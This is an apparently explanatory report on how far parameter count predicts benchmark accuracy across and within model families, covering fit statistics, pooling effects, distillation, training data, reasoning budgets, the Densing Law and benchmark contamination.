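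The last step, from 38B to 78B, is also the shortest. It only doubles the model's size, whereas the step from 8B to 38B nearly quintuples it. At the rate of the earlier steps, the doubling should have added about 4 points, but it added 1.3. Some of the shortfall may come from quantisation, which stores each weight with less precision. Peinl and Tischler quantised the models above 70B so that each would fit on one graphics processor. When they quantised the 14B and 38B models as a check, accuracy fell by less than a point, so quantisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the 72B model scored 40.9%, below the 32B model's 43.3%, which they attribute to a fault in the quantised version. The slowdown is milder in the published MMMU scores they list for comparison, where InternVL3's last doubling added 2.5 points, compared with about 3.5 at the earlier rate.

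These results suggest that gains get smaller above about 32B, but they don't establish how much smaller. The largest Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models don't settle this because both are MoE models, and the answer depends on whether we use their total or active size. The lines through the dense models predict MMMU scores of about 68% and 69% at the total sizes of 235B and 241B. The models scored 64.2% and 63.2%, which looks like a slowdown. But the same lines predict only about 56% and 58% at the active sizes of 22B and 28B, so by that measure both models did better than expected.

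### Why a high R² from a few models is weak evidence

A straight line has two adjustable numbers, the slope and the intercept, so it fits any two points exactly, with an R² of 1. Most families have three to six sizes, which leaves only one to four more points to test the fit.

If a family has three sizes evenly spaced on the logarithmic axis, and scores never fall as size increases, R² is at least 0.75, even if the whole gain comes in one step. With four evenly spaced sizes, the minimum is 0.6. Qwen3-VL's dense sizes are less evenly spaced, and a score that jumped between 2B and 4B and then stayed flat would give an R² of 0.47. The actual R² on BLINK is 0.50, so it mostly reflects one jump.

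High R² values can also arise by chance. If scores were drawn at random from a normal distribution, regardless of model size, about one in five sets of three models would have an R² above 0.9, though half of those lines would slope downwards. With four models, about one in twenty sets would exceed 0.9.

This limits what the range of 0.74 to 0.94 for scholarly references can show. Two of the four families, Mistral and Qwen3, had three models each. Llama had six models but only four sizes, because two were 70B models and two were versions of the 405B model. Smith and colleagues treat these fits only as descriptions of the models they tested.

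R² can also be high when the trend clearly bends. The five Qwen3.5 scores give an R² of 0.90 and an overall slope of 26 points per tenfold increase in size, but the slopes between adjacent sizes range from 9 to 64. The overall slope predicts a gain of about 12.5 points from 9B to 27B, nearly three times the actual gain of 4.3.

The slope is also uncertain. For Qwen3-VL on MMMU, where R² is 0.94, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 21 points per tenfold increase in model size. The interval for InternVL3.5 is much narrower, about 7 to 17, despite a slightly lower R², because it has six dense models rather than four.

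The main evidence that larger models usually score higher is that the pattern recurs, with scores rising in 94 of the 99 steps to a larger model. These steps are not independent, because the same models appear on every benchmark, but they cover four families, and the studies of medical questions, common sense and references found the same pattern. There is much less evidence that the relationship within a family is a straight line, and a fit to four points can't establish that.

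### Why a family is not a controlled experiment

Members of a family usually share an architecture and much of their training, so comparing them avoids many of the differences between developers. For example, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes a shared four-stage pretraining schedule of about 2.2 trillion tokens. The schedule first trains only the connection between the vision encoder and the language model, then trains the whole model on progressively longer inputs.

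But the models differ in more than size. The Qwen Team built them on Qwen3 language models. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says the team trained the lightweight ones, including those from 0.6B to 8B, with "strong-to-weak distillation", in which a smaller model learns to reproduce the outputs of a stronger one. The report credits this method for small models that outperform older models with more parameters. The later training of Qwen3-VL also includes distillation from stronger teachers, and the 2B and 4B models have a smaller vision encoder than the rest.

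Distillation can raise a small model's score as much as a fourfold increase in size. *Gated Relational Alignment via Confidence-based Distillation for Efficient VLMs* (2026) tested a method of distilling Qwen3-VL-8B into the 2B model. The 2B's average score rose from 67.3% to 76.7%, slightly above the 8B's 76.3%. Without distillation, the 8B led by 9 points, equivalent to a slope of about 15 points per tenfold increase in size. If a developer distils only its smaller models, the family's line will therefore be flatter than it would be from size alone.

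Other differences make the line steeper. For example, developers often train larger models on more text. Meta trained Llama 3 models on up to 15 trillion tokens, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), but *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) lists 9 trillion for Llama-3.2-1B. The extra text probably matters little here, because under the Hoffmann formula, going from 9 to 15 trillion tokens lowers the loss by only about 0.013, compared with 0.19 for going from 1B to 10B parameters. The amount of training text differs more within the K2-Horizon family, by more than fourfold.

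In vision-language families, the encoder may change as well. InternVL3's encoder grows from 300 million parameters in the 14B model to 6 billion in the 38B. Peinl and Tischler compared this step with a similar one in Ovis2, which uses Qwen2.5 language models of the same sizes but enlarges its encoder much less. InternVL3 gained 4.1 points and Ovis2 gained 3.1, so the much bigger encoder helped at most a little on the study's questions.

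Larger models may also have been trained on more of the benchmark questions, and Saxena and colleagues could not rule this out. Outsiders can seldom check what a model was trained on. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), which compared smaller and larger members of six families, notes that the released files do not show how much data or compute went into each size.

These differences matter little to someone choosing between a family's released models, because the measured gap is the gap they will get on that benchmark. They do matter to a developer deciding whether to train a larger model, because some make the measured slope too steep and others make it too flat. For most families, nobody outside the company can tell which effect is stronger.

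## Across families, how much of the difference in accuracy does size explain?

Across families, size explains from less than 1% to about 90% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the task, the range of sizes and the families included. Li's test of obscure facts is at the top end, with an R² of 0.91 over a 10,000-fold range of sizes. Many results are far lower because pooling families combines the gain from using a larger model within a family with differences between families that have little to do with size.

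### From under 1% to more than half

In an influential early study from 2022, Liang and colleagues found no task on which size predicted accuracy well across all 30 of their language models. A narrow range of sizes can't explain this, since the models ranged from 6B parameters or less to 530B (TNLG v2, from Microsoft and NVIDIA).

Models of that time did seem to need a minimum size to do well. Only ten models won more than 55% of their head-to-head comparisons, and all ten had at least 50B parameters. Above that minimum, size predicted accuracy poorly. A 52B model from Anthropic came third, just behind TNLG v2, which was ten times larger. The two were about equally accurate on most tasks, but TNLG v2 was well ahead on two tests of factual knowledge (38.5% to 28.7% and 34.3% to 22.3%). One pair of models is weak evidence, but the result fits the argument that storing facts depends more directly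 on size than other skills do.

Later studies of open models give a wide range of answers. *DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) tests whether vision-language models can identify the type and strength of the distortion in a photo, using 27 types that include blurring and rotation. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (Lillepalu and Alumäe, 2025) tests language models on Estonian exams, trivia, grammar, vocabulary and news summaries. The table compares these two with the gaze test, the medical image questions and EuraGovExam from earlier sections. The gaze result is as published, and the other rows are calculated from the open models' published scores. The last column is the standard deviation of the residuals.

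| Benchmark | Models | Sizes | Points per tenfold | R² | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 106 | up to 100B | not reported | under 0.01 | not reported |
| Medical images | 9 | 2B to 27B | 24.5 | 0.14 | 21 points |
| DistortBench | 17 | 3B to 38B | 8.3 | 0.19 | 7 points |
| EuraGovExam | 14 | 2B to 72B | 17.6 | 0.38 | 9.5 points |
| Estonian | 19 | 4B to 1T | 9.4 | 0.55 | 6.5 points |

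The medical benchmark has the steepest line but the lowest R² of the four fits, because models of the same size differ so much in accuracy. Of its three 7B models, two scored about 40% and the third, LLaVA-Med, scored 7.5%. The Estonian line is much shallower, but its R² is higher because the models lie closer to the line and cover a far wider range of sizes.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

Most models were guessing on the gaze test. *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* reports that 94 of 111 models did not score significantly above the 42% chance level on its 900 photos. When models guess, the differences between their scores are mostly luck, which no property of a model, including size, can predict. On a test of that length, luck moves a score by about 1.6 points either way. The task is feasible, since people got 89% of the questions right. In follow-up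 tests on a handful of models, the researchers found that the models relied on the direction of the person's head and made little use of the eyes. They suspect that the training data is the cause.

With 106 models, an R² this low is a fairly precise estimate. If the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would rule out an R² above about 0.08. But the estimate comes from models that mostly can't do the task, so size might still help once models begin to use the eyes in the image.

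The range of sizes matters as much as the task. The Estonian models span a factor of 250 in size, while those in the medical study and DistortBench span a factor of about 13. Among the nine Estonian models of 27B or less, the slope is 14.0 points per tenfold increase in size, steeper than for all 19 models, but R² is only 0.20, almost the same as on DistortBench. Much of the gap in R² between the full Estonian results and DistortBench could therefore come from the larger models in the Estonian study, rather than from size mattering more for Estonian than for spotting distortions.

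A few specialised models can also loosen the fit. Llama-3.1 8B scored 24.4% on the Estonian benchmark, and a version that the EstLLM project trained further on Estonian scored 45.4%. At 9.4 points per tenfold increase in size, an ordinary model would need to be more than 100 times larger to gain that much. EuroLLM-9B, a model for European languages, is also far above the fitted line. Without these two models, the slope rises to 11.8 points and R² to 0.79. One reason to exclude them, independent of their scores, is that their developers aimed them at languages like Estonian, but the result then describes only general-purpose models.

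The benchmark's tasks differ just as much. Lillepalu and Alumäe found that scores followed size most closely on exams and trivia, which depend on factual knowledge, and varied more between similar-sized models on language tasks. Fitting a line to each task across the same 19 models gives an R² of 0.81 for the exams and 0.35 for putting Estonian nouns and adjectives into the right grammatical case. The extra Estonian training raised Llama's score on the grammatical task from 9.9% to 81.1%, but its exam score only from 54.2% to 57.5%. An R² for the whole benchmark therefore depends on how many tasks of each kind it includes.

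On DistortBench, how much of the difference in accuracy size explains depends on how parameters are counted. Two of the models are mixture-of-experts models with 3B active parameters. The results table lists Qwen3.5 35B by its total size and Kimi-VL by its active size, so the two are plotted more than tenfold apart in size even though they use the same number of parameters per token. Plotting Qwen3.5 35B at 3B as well lowers the slope from 8.3 points to 3.7 and R² from 0.19 to 0.03. Either count can be reasonable, but a plot that mixes them has no clear meaning.

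Some studies average scores across models of similar size, which hides how weakly size predicts the score of any one model. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), which tests vision-language models on vaguely worded questions, reports average scores of 8.5% for models with up to 4B parameters, 14.6% for those with 8B to 14B and 30.1% for those with 30B or more. The 95% confidence interval for the largest models is narrow, from 29.7% to 30.5%, but it applies only to the group's average.

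### Taking the EuraGovExam plot apart

EuraGovExam is in the middle of the table, and its 14 open models show how a middling R² can arise. A refit using the sizes in the models' names, plus 4.2B for Phi-3.5-vision, whose name gives no size, has an R² of 0.38 and a slope of 17.6 points per tenfold increase in size. Kim and colleagues report 0.41 and 16.8, and the small differences may come from rounding in the names.

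All the fits below are calculations from the published table.

| Models in the fit | Number | Points per tenfold | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| All open models | 14 | 17.6 | 0.38 |
| Only those above chance | 8 | 11.3 | 0.88 |
| Only Qwen and Ovis2 | 7 | 11.2 | 0.86 |
| All except the largest (72B) | 13 | 14.4 | 0.22 |
| All except the smallest (2B) | 13 | 24.4 | 0.53 |

Six of the 14 models (Phi-3.5-vision, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and four LLaVA models) scored between 7.2% and 19.0%, below the 23.7% expected from random guessing. Chance can't explain this, because on 8,000 questions it would move a guesser's score by only about half a point.

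Scores below chance are probably caused by the scoring rule, which counts a reply without a correctly formatted final answer as wrong. Kim and colleagues interpret the lowest scores as a sign of guessing, since they were about equally low in every region and subject. Guessing alone would give about 24%, but a model that guessed and followed the format only 30% of the time would score 7.2%, the same as the lowest-scoring model. Four of the ten failures that the researchers examined in detail contained no valid answer. Three of those came from models that scored below chance overall and one came from Claude Sonnet 4, so stronger models can have this problem too.

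Format can matter this much on other benchmarks too. Liang and colleagues tested OPT-175B on HellaSwag, a set of questions about how everyday situations continue. The model scored 79.1% when they had it rate each option separately and 30.2% when they listed the options together and asked for the letter of the answer.

Dropping the six low-scoring models from the EuraGovExam plot raises R² from 0.38 to 0.88 and reduces the typical error from 9.5 points to 2.3. But these models were dropped for their low accuracy, and accuracy is what the line is supposed to predict. This is called selection on the outcome, and it can produce a close fit by itself, so the higher R² doesn't establish that the remaining models show the true relationship or that the low scores are noise from the answer format.

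Suppose three 7B models score 10%, 20% and 30%, and three 70B models score 30%, 40% and 50%. The slope is 20 points per tenfold increase in size. If we drop every model that scores below 25%, only the best 7B model and all three 70B models remain, and the slope falls to 10 points. The cutoff removes more small models than large ones, so small models look better than they are.

Keeping all 14 models creates a different problem, because the fit then mixes the ability to answer exam questions with the ability to end a reply in the required form. The slope of 17.6 describes scores under the benchmark's own rules, which matters to someone whose software also needs a fixed format. The slope of 11.3 is probably closer to how knowledge and reading ability rise with size among models that can take the test, but selection may have made it too shallow.

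It would be better to deal with unreadable answers before fitting anything. Goyal and colleagues counted only the replies from which they could extract an answer, and reported the share they excluded for each model. It was never above 3.4%, so the exclusions hardly affect their results. On a benchmark where a model leaves most questions unanswered, this method could overstate its accuracy, since it may have answered only the easy ones. The gaze researchers raised this objection and therefore told models that they had to choose an option. They then matched each reply to an option using templates, a second language model and, as a last resort, their own reading. Applying that procedure to the stored EuraGovExam replies would show how much of the scatter comes from format.

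A subset can also be chosen by language model, without looking at scores. At least seven of the eight models above chance use Qwen language models. Four are Qwen's own vision-language models, and the three Ovis2 models use Qwen2.5. A line through those seven has a slope of 11.2 points and an R² of 0.86, almost the same as the line for all eight. The high R² may therefore reflect how much these models have in common more than a general law of size.

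The results within individual families are consistent with this. Qwen2-VL gains about 12.3 points per tenfold increase in size from its 2B to its 72B model, and Ovis2 gains about 11.9 from 8B to 32B. This is not independent confirmation, because these two families include six of the eight models that score above chance. The slopes also average over very different questions. The three Qwen2-VL models gain about 27 points per tenfold increase in size on the questions from Taiwan and about 8 on those from Japan.

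### Pooled and within-family slopes answer different questions

On EuraGovExam, the pooled slope is about 5 points steeper than the slope within families. This gap has an exact explanation. A pooled slope is a weighted average of two others:

pooled slope = w × within-family slope + (1 − w) × between-family slope

The within-family slope comes from comparing each model only with others in its family. The between-family slope comes from a line fitted to the family averages, where a family with more models counts for more. The weight w is the share of the variation in log size that lies within families.

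If we count each generation as its own family, w is 0.69 for EuraGovExam, the within-family slope is 12.6 and the between-family slope is 28.8. The pooled slope is then 0.69 × 12.6 + 0.31 × 28.8, or 17.6. The within-family slope is slightly above the 12.3 and 11.9 because it also includes the two LLaVA-1.5 models. The between-family slope is steep largely because of which models the researchers tested. The low-scoring families had only models of 13B or less in the plot, while InternVL2.5 had only a high-scoring 38B model. This difference between families raises the pooled slope 5 points above the within-family slope.

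In the medical study, pooling has the opposite effect. *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* tested models on 1,000 questions about scans, heart traces and tissue images, three-quarters of which contained a trap, such as a false claim about the image. The four families with more than one size gained between 13 and 36 points per tenfold increase in parameters, but they started from very different levels of accuracy. MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, scored 57.1%, while the general-purpose Qwen3-VL 4B scored 64.2% with less than a sixth of the parameters. The slope is about 34 within families but only about 4 between them, so pooling the models gives a lower slope, 24.5, than the one within families.

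MedGemma's gain also shows that a slope can reflect something other than the effect of size on medical skill. The 4B and 27B models both scored 51.2% on the plain questions, which had no trap, so the larger model's entire lead comes from the trick questions. For instance, when the question assumed something false, the 27B model answered correctly 70.0% of the time and the 4B model 2.4%.

The two slopes can even point in opposite directions. Take just two families from the medical study:

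| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 64.2% (4B) | 72.9% (8B) |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40.3% (7B) | 43.9% (13B) |

Accuracy rises with size in both families. But a single line through all four data points falls by about 32 accuracy points for each tenfold increase in size, because the better family has the smaller models. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, can occur whenever a newer or better family comes in smaller sizes than the ones it is plotted with.

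Other studies also find that accuracy rises with size within families and that some families are more accurate than others at the same size, though without a reversal. On German school questions, Peinl and Tischler found that Gemma 3 was well above the trend line for InternVL3 and Ovis2, and that Mistral Small 3.1, at 24B, and Qwen2.5-VL 32B did exceptionally well for their size. *VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on questions about videos, many of them designed to mislead. Within families, the larger model was more accurate in every case but one.

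Which slope to use depends on the decision. Someone considering a larger model from a family they already use needs the within-family slope, preferably for that family. Someone who knows only a model's size can only use the pooled line, and should expect the prediction to be off by the typical error in the first table. Neither slope helps much in choosing between a large model from one family and a small one from another, and the measured scores are a better guide.

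A single fit can use one common slope and a separate height for each family. On the medical data, this raises R² from 0.14 to above 0.99. That increase is less impressive than it looks, because the fit uses six adjustable numbers for nine models, and one of the five families has a single model, which its own height fits perfectly. The common slope is useful, but the R² mostly shows that families differ, and it can't help predict the accuracy of a model from a family that is not in the data.

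### Related models are not separate pieces of evidence

The usual formulas for uncertainty assume that each point's residual is independent of the others, which is rarely true in a plot of related models. On EuraGovExam, all four Qwen models are 5 to 13 points above the pooled line, all three Ovis2 models are 2 to 5 points above it, and all four LLaVA models are 8 to 15 points below it. Once we know where one LLaVA model is, the other three add little information about how models in general depart from the line.

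This makes the evidence for a trend weaker than the number of points suggests. Kim and colleagues report a p-value below 0.01, meaning a trend this strong would arise less than 1% of the time if size and accuracy were unrelated. Even if the 14 models were independent, an R² of 0.41 would give a p-value of about 0.014 in the usual two-sided test. If we average the models in each family (Qwen, Ovis2, LLaVA, InternVL, Llama and Phi) and fit a line to the six averages, the slope is still positive, at about 26 points per tenfold increase in size, but the p-value is about 0.11. This test understates the evidence because averaging discards the comparisons within families, which all favour the larger model. The strength of the evidence is therefore somewhere between what the two tests suggest.

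The repetition is more obvious in DistortBench. Its 17 open entries, eight of them Qwen3.5, cover only 12 combinations of family and size, because five models appear twice, once answering directly and once reasoning first. Leaving out the reasoning versions barely changes the slope (from 8.3 to 8.7 points) or R² (from 0.19 to 0.16). The five extra entries made the line look better supported but added little information about size.

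The same caution applies to the larger studies. In a collection of 106 vision-language models, many will share a language model, a vision encoder or training data, so there are fewer than 106 independent cases, though nobody has worked out how many. A careful analysis would treat each family as one unit, for example by resampling whole families to estimate uncertainty.

### A few models set the slope

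A model's effect on the slope is also proportional to how far its size is from the average, measured on the logarithmic axis. In the EuraGovExam fit, the average is about 11B. If the 72B model had scored 10 points higher, the slope would have risen by 3.9 points per tenfold increase in size. If a 7B model had scored 10 points higher, the slope would have fallen by only 0.9.

Most open models are small or medium-sized, and researchers often include only one or two of the largest, which are the most expensive to run. These few models usually have the most influence on the fitted line. On EuraGovExam, the single 72B model accounts for about a third of the variation in log size. Without it, the slope falls from 17.6 to 14.4 and R² from 0.38 to 0.22.

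A small model can affect the slope just as much. Qwen2-VL-2B scored 25.5%, which is barely above chance but 13 points above the line for its size. Without it, the slope rises to 24.4. There is no good reason to drop either model, and both belong to the same family. But leaving out just one of the 14 models can give a slope anywhere from 14 to 24 points per tenfold increase in size, so although the plot is good evidence that larger models tended to score higher, it is poor evidence of how much higher.

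## Why do models of the same size score so differently?

Models of the same size score differently mainly because their developers trained them on different amounts and kinds of text, refined them differently afterwards, and let them reason for different lengths of time before answering. Some of these choices can raise a score as much as making the model several times larger. Most of them have also improved over the years, so a plot of accuracy against size partly reflects when each model came out.

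### Training text and compute

Training adjusts a model's parameters slightly after every batch of text, so a model trained on more text has more chances to learn rare facts and patterns. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations for N parameters and D tokens. A developer can therefore use the same compute to train a large model such as Gopher on less text, or a smaller model such as Chinchilla on more text.

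Xiao and colleagues note that Meta's training text grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama-1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. Under the Hoffmann formula, that increase lowers the loss of a 7B model from 2.04 to 1.96. With only 1.4 trillion tokens, a model would need about 37B parameters, roughly five times as many, to reach the same loss. On a benchmark where accuracy rises 10 points per tenfold increase in size, the extra text would therefore separate two 7B models by about 7 points. The estimate is rough, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to models trained on at most 500 billion tokens.

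In this comparison, the 7B model takes about twice as much compute to train as the 37B one. Developers often accept this because a smaller model uses less compute each time someone runs it.

### What the text contains

A model learns more about a task from text that resembles it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measured this effect with more than 500 models. The researchers ranked web documents by their similarity to practice questions from ten benchmarks and trained on the top tenth. They reached the same accuracy with about half the compute required with a strong general-purpose selection method, and about a fifth of that required with unfiltered web text. When model size and training data grow in proportion, compute grows with the square of size, so these savings correspond to models about 1.4 and 2.2 times as large.

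Some of that gain is specific to the ten benchmarks, and it came with somewhat weaker broader abilities. But models trained on text chosen to match 39 other benchmarks still did at least as well on the original ten as models trained with the general-purpose method.

### Distillation and post-training

A small model can learn more from distillation than from ordinary text, because the stronger model's outputs often include the probability of every possible next token, not just the one that follows. Distillation lifted Qwen3-VL-2B to the level of the 8B model, but it doesn't always make a small model unusually good for its size. Xiao and colleagues compared five models that Meta, Google and NVIDIA had made by distilling or pruning (cutting down) larger ones. Only Gemma-2-9B did better for its size than the model it came from, and they suspect that the others needed more training. These results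 are compatible because a distilled 2B model can beat an ordinary 2B model and still have less ability per parameter than the model it was distilled from.

Post-training is the further training that a developer gives a base model, the product of initial training on general text. It typically uses instructions, worked solutions and graded answers, and it teaches the model to apply what it has already learned. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured the effect of a small amount of such training. They fine-tuned base models from before November 2023 with a single pass through a set of multiple-choice questions from benchmarks other than MMLU. This raised MMLU scores by an average of 8.6 points. Similar fine-tuning on maths problems raised GSM8K scores by 22.3 points.

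The multiple-choice set contained about 30 million tokens, roughly 1/47,000 of Llama-1's training text. That is too little to teach a model much about MMLU's 57 subjects, so most of the gain probably came from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions.

### Reasoning before the answer

Models with the same parameter count can do different amounts of computation per question. A model that writes out its reasoning does more, because it runs through its parameters again for every token, and it can also build on its intermediate results. A 7B dense model that writes 10,000 tokens does about as many operations as a 700B dense model that writes 100.

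*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) plots success against the total number of tokens a model may use. On most benchmarks, newer models scored higher at the largest budget, and they often began to solve tasks at a smaller one. They also gained more from each further tenfold increase in tokens on some benchmarks but not others. A model's score therefore depends on the token budget as well as its size, and a tight budget can hide part of a newer model's advantage.

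Reasoning can raise a model's score even on a test of factual recall. In *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence re-ran Li's size estimates from the test of obscure facts. The estimate for Grok-4.20 was 110B parameters with reasoning off and 540B with it on, which corresponds to a difference of about 10 points in score. For Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning multiplied the estimate by 2.2. After Benjamin and Lawrence removed a scoring rule that raised negative scores to zero, the factor fell to 1.2 for Claude but only to 3.9 for Grok.

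### How much do design choices add to a prediction from size?

In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) estimated the combined effect of such choices across 92 open base models from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They recorded each model's size, number of training tokens and architecture details, along with the shares of web pages, code, books, reference works and academic writing in its training text. Many developers publish little about their data, so the researchers also generated 5,000 to 10,000 texts from each model with an empty prompt and sorted them by type. Where they could check, the share of web-like text in these samples correlated strongly with the share in the training data (r = 0.92).

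They then built two predictors for each of 12 benchmarks. One used only size and training tokens, and the other could also use the design features. Both were sets of decision trees, which can fit a curve of any shape. For comparison, they fitted a linear function of the logarithms of size and tokens, and also predicted the median score every time. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, on models left out of the fit.

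| Benchmark | Guessing the median | Log-linear fit | Trees: size and tokens | Trees: design features added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (five examples in the prompt) | 12.3 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 15.7 | 11.0 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 11.8 | 8.6 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 16.9 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 12.3 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 |

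Design features reduced the error on every benchmark, by between 3% (on MathQA, a set of maths questions) and 28% (on Lambada). These reductions are relative, and modest in absolute terms. On MMLU, the error fell by only about half a point. The reductions may also be slightly overstated, because Liu and colleagues kept a feature only if it lowered the error on these same models.

On MMLU and GSM8K, replacing the straight line with a tree-based model roughly halved the prediction error, probably because many small models score near the floor on both. Adding design features helped much less. On Lambada, nearly all the improvement came from the design features and almost none from the switch to trees. Even the best predictor was off by 3 to 7 points on the benchmarks in the table, which means that much of the difference between similar models comes from things their public documentation doesn't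 capture.

The share of code in the training text stood out among the design features. Models trained on a larger share of code did better on HumanEval and worse on several tests of language and common sense. This makes sense if the number of training tokens is fixed, because each token of code then replaces a token of prose. A share of 15% to 25% code seemed to balance performance on the two kinds of test.

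Liu and colleagues checked this by training 460M-parameter models on different data mixtures, each for 10 billion tokens. They compared losses because accuracy differences would be unreliable in models this small. The best share of code was about 8% for language tasks alone and 15% to 25% for language and code together. The experiment provides causal evidence, but only for one small model size and an early stage of training.

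The architecture choices studied, apart from those that set the model's scale, had small effects. With size and tokens held fixed, and after a correction for publication bias, the largest effect was a gain of about 3.4 points for grouped-query attention. Developers use that technique to save memory, not to raise accuracy, so the gain may come from other improvements in the newer models that use it.

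Apart from the results for the 460M models, the study's evidence is correlational, and developers who changed one design choice usually changed others too. The study warns that popular design choices change over time and that developers may be more likely to release models that turned out well. It also excludes mixture-of-experts and post-trained models and includes few models above 50B, so it offers little guidance on the largest open models of 2026.

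### What newer models do better

A model's release date is a proxy for many of these differences. A newer model can beat a much larger older one. For example, *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that Falcon-40B outscored the 175B GPT-3 with less training compute.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues investigated where this lead comes from. They divided 56 base models, from 70 million to 70B parameters, into those trained before and after November 2023. From about that date, developers began to describe putting instructions and test-like questions into their initial training. The researchers then fitted

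accuracy = chance + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × new

where C is training compute and c is the level of log C at which scores begin to rise above chance. The variable "new" is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. More training text can't explain that lead, because C already includes it.

Next, they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice questions and tested them again. The lead shrank to half a point on both benchmarks, too small to distinguish from zero. R² rose from 0.94 to 0.99 on MMLU and from 0.90 to 0.96 on GSM8K. Much of the scatter among models with equal compute therefore came from how much each had already been trained on that kind of question. The researchers call this "training on the test task" and regard it as legitimate, unlike training on the test questions themselves.

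A further experiment suggests that the newer models had not simply memorised answers. On HellaSwag and on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, they had no clear lead when the researchers scored each answer option separately. When the researchers listed the options and asked the models to pick one, the newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. Memorised answers should have helped them in both formats.

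Someone who uses these models without fine-tuning still benefits from the newer models' higher scores, but a developer who plans to fine-tune on plenty of task data has less reason to expect a newer model to outscore an older one at equal compute.

### The Densing Law, step by step

Xiao and colleagues expressed the progress of newer models as a growth rate, which they call the Densing Law. They measure a model's capability density, which is the size a reference model would need to match its score, divided by the model's actual size.

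1. They train reference models of six sizes, from 5 million to 0.8B parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. The text comes from the training data of MiniCPM-3-4B, one of the team's own models.
2. They fit the power law for the loss on worked answers, L = a/N^α + b/D^β. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning in those answers.
3. They fit the S-curve described earlier, accuracy = d + c/(1 + exp(k(L − m))).
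4. They run both formulas backwards. A score S corresponds to the loss L = m + (1/k) ln(c/(S − d) − 1). The effective size is then (a/(L − b/D^β))^(1/α), with D set to one trillion tokens. Dividing this by the model's actual size gives its density.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the loss at one trillion tokens is 0.6/N^0.3 + 0.2, with N in billions, and that accuracy runs from 25% to 100%, with its halfway point at a loss of 0.5 and k = 8. A 4B model scores 62.5%, which is halfway, so its score corresponds to a loss of 0.5. The size term, 0.6/N^0.3, must then be 0.3, so N^0.3 is 2 and N is about 10. The model's effective size is therefore about 10B, and its density is about 10/4 = 2.5.

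Xiao and colleagues calculated the density of 29 open base models released since Llama-1 in February 2023, using MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard, a set of harder maths problems called MATH, and two coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP. Llama-1 had a density below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. The best density so far followed

ln(best density) = A × t + B

with t in days and A about 0.007. It therefore doubled about every 3.3 months, or grew 12-fold in a year. As an example, they point to MiniCPM-1-2.4B, which matched Mistral-7B four months after its release with about a third of the parameters.

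The later version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, gives a slightly slower rate. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, this version covers 51 models up to April 2025 and finds a doubling every 3.5 months, or about 11-fold growth in a year.

### How reliable is the doubling time?

The calculation extrapolates a long way from small models. The largest reference model has 0.8B parameters and saw about 50 billion tokens, but the formula assumes a trillion. A 9B model with a density of 3 has an effective size of 27B, more than 30 times the size of the largest reference model. The team's successful predictions for two larger models tested only the step from loss to accuracy. An error in the earlier step, from size to loss, could change the doubling time as well as the densities, because the logarithm of effective size is proportional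 to 1/α.

Density is also very sensitive to small changes in the score. The table continues the made-up example of the 4B model.

| Score | Effective size | Density |
|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 10B | 2.5 |
| 67.5% | 15B | 3.7 |
| 72.5% | 24B | 6.0 |
| 90% | 1.6T | 390 |
| 91% | 3.7T | 930 |

Ten extra points in the middle of the curve multiply the density by 2.4, about as much as the trend does in four months. Near the top, one extra point has the same effect. Above about 94%, the formula gives no effective size, because even an infinitely large reference model trained on a trillion tokens would not score that high. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks will need replacing as models approach full marks.

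Another weakness is that the trend line follows only the best models, so a typical new model will be less dense than the line implies. The record can never fall, and it tends to rise as more models appear, even if the typical model gets no better. If the densities of 29 models varied at random around a constant level, with a typical spread of a factor of two, the best would still be about four times the average. The actual rise was more than 30-fold, so this effect could explain some of the growth but not all of it. The trend's high R² (0.91 in one part of the preprint, 0.93 in another) is also less impressive because a series that never falls tends to lie close to a rising line.

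Benchmark scores can also rise because the training data contains material very similar to the test questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched 260 gigabytes of the open model Olmo 3's public training data for "semantic duplicates", which pose the same problem as a test question in different words. The search found at least one for every question in MBPP, one of the five Densing Law benchmarks. Standard filters for removing test questions, even when combined, removed only 0.57% of the MBPP duplicates.

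Such duplicates can raise scores even on questions they don't copy. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the MBPP questions, and accuracy on the other half rose by 7 points. In another experiment, they added rewritten questions from MuSR, a reasoning test, to the training data at 4 per 10,000 items, their estimate of the natural rate. Accuracy on the remaining MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, while related benchmarks mostly showed no gain.

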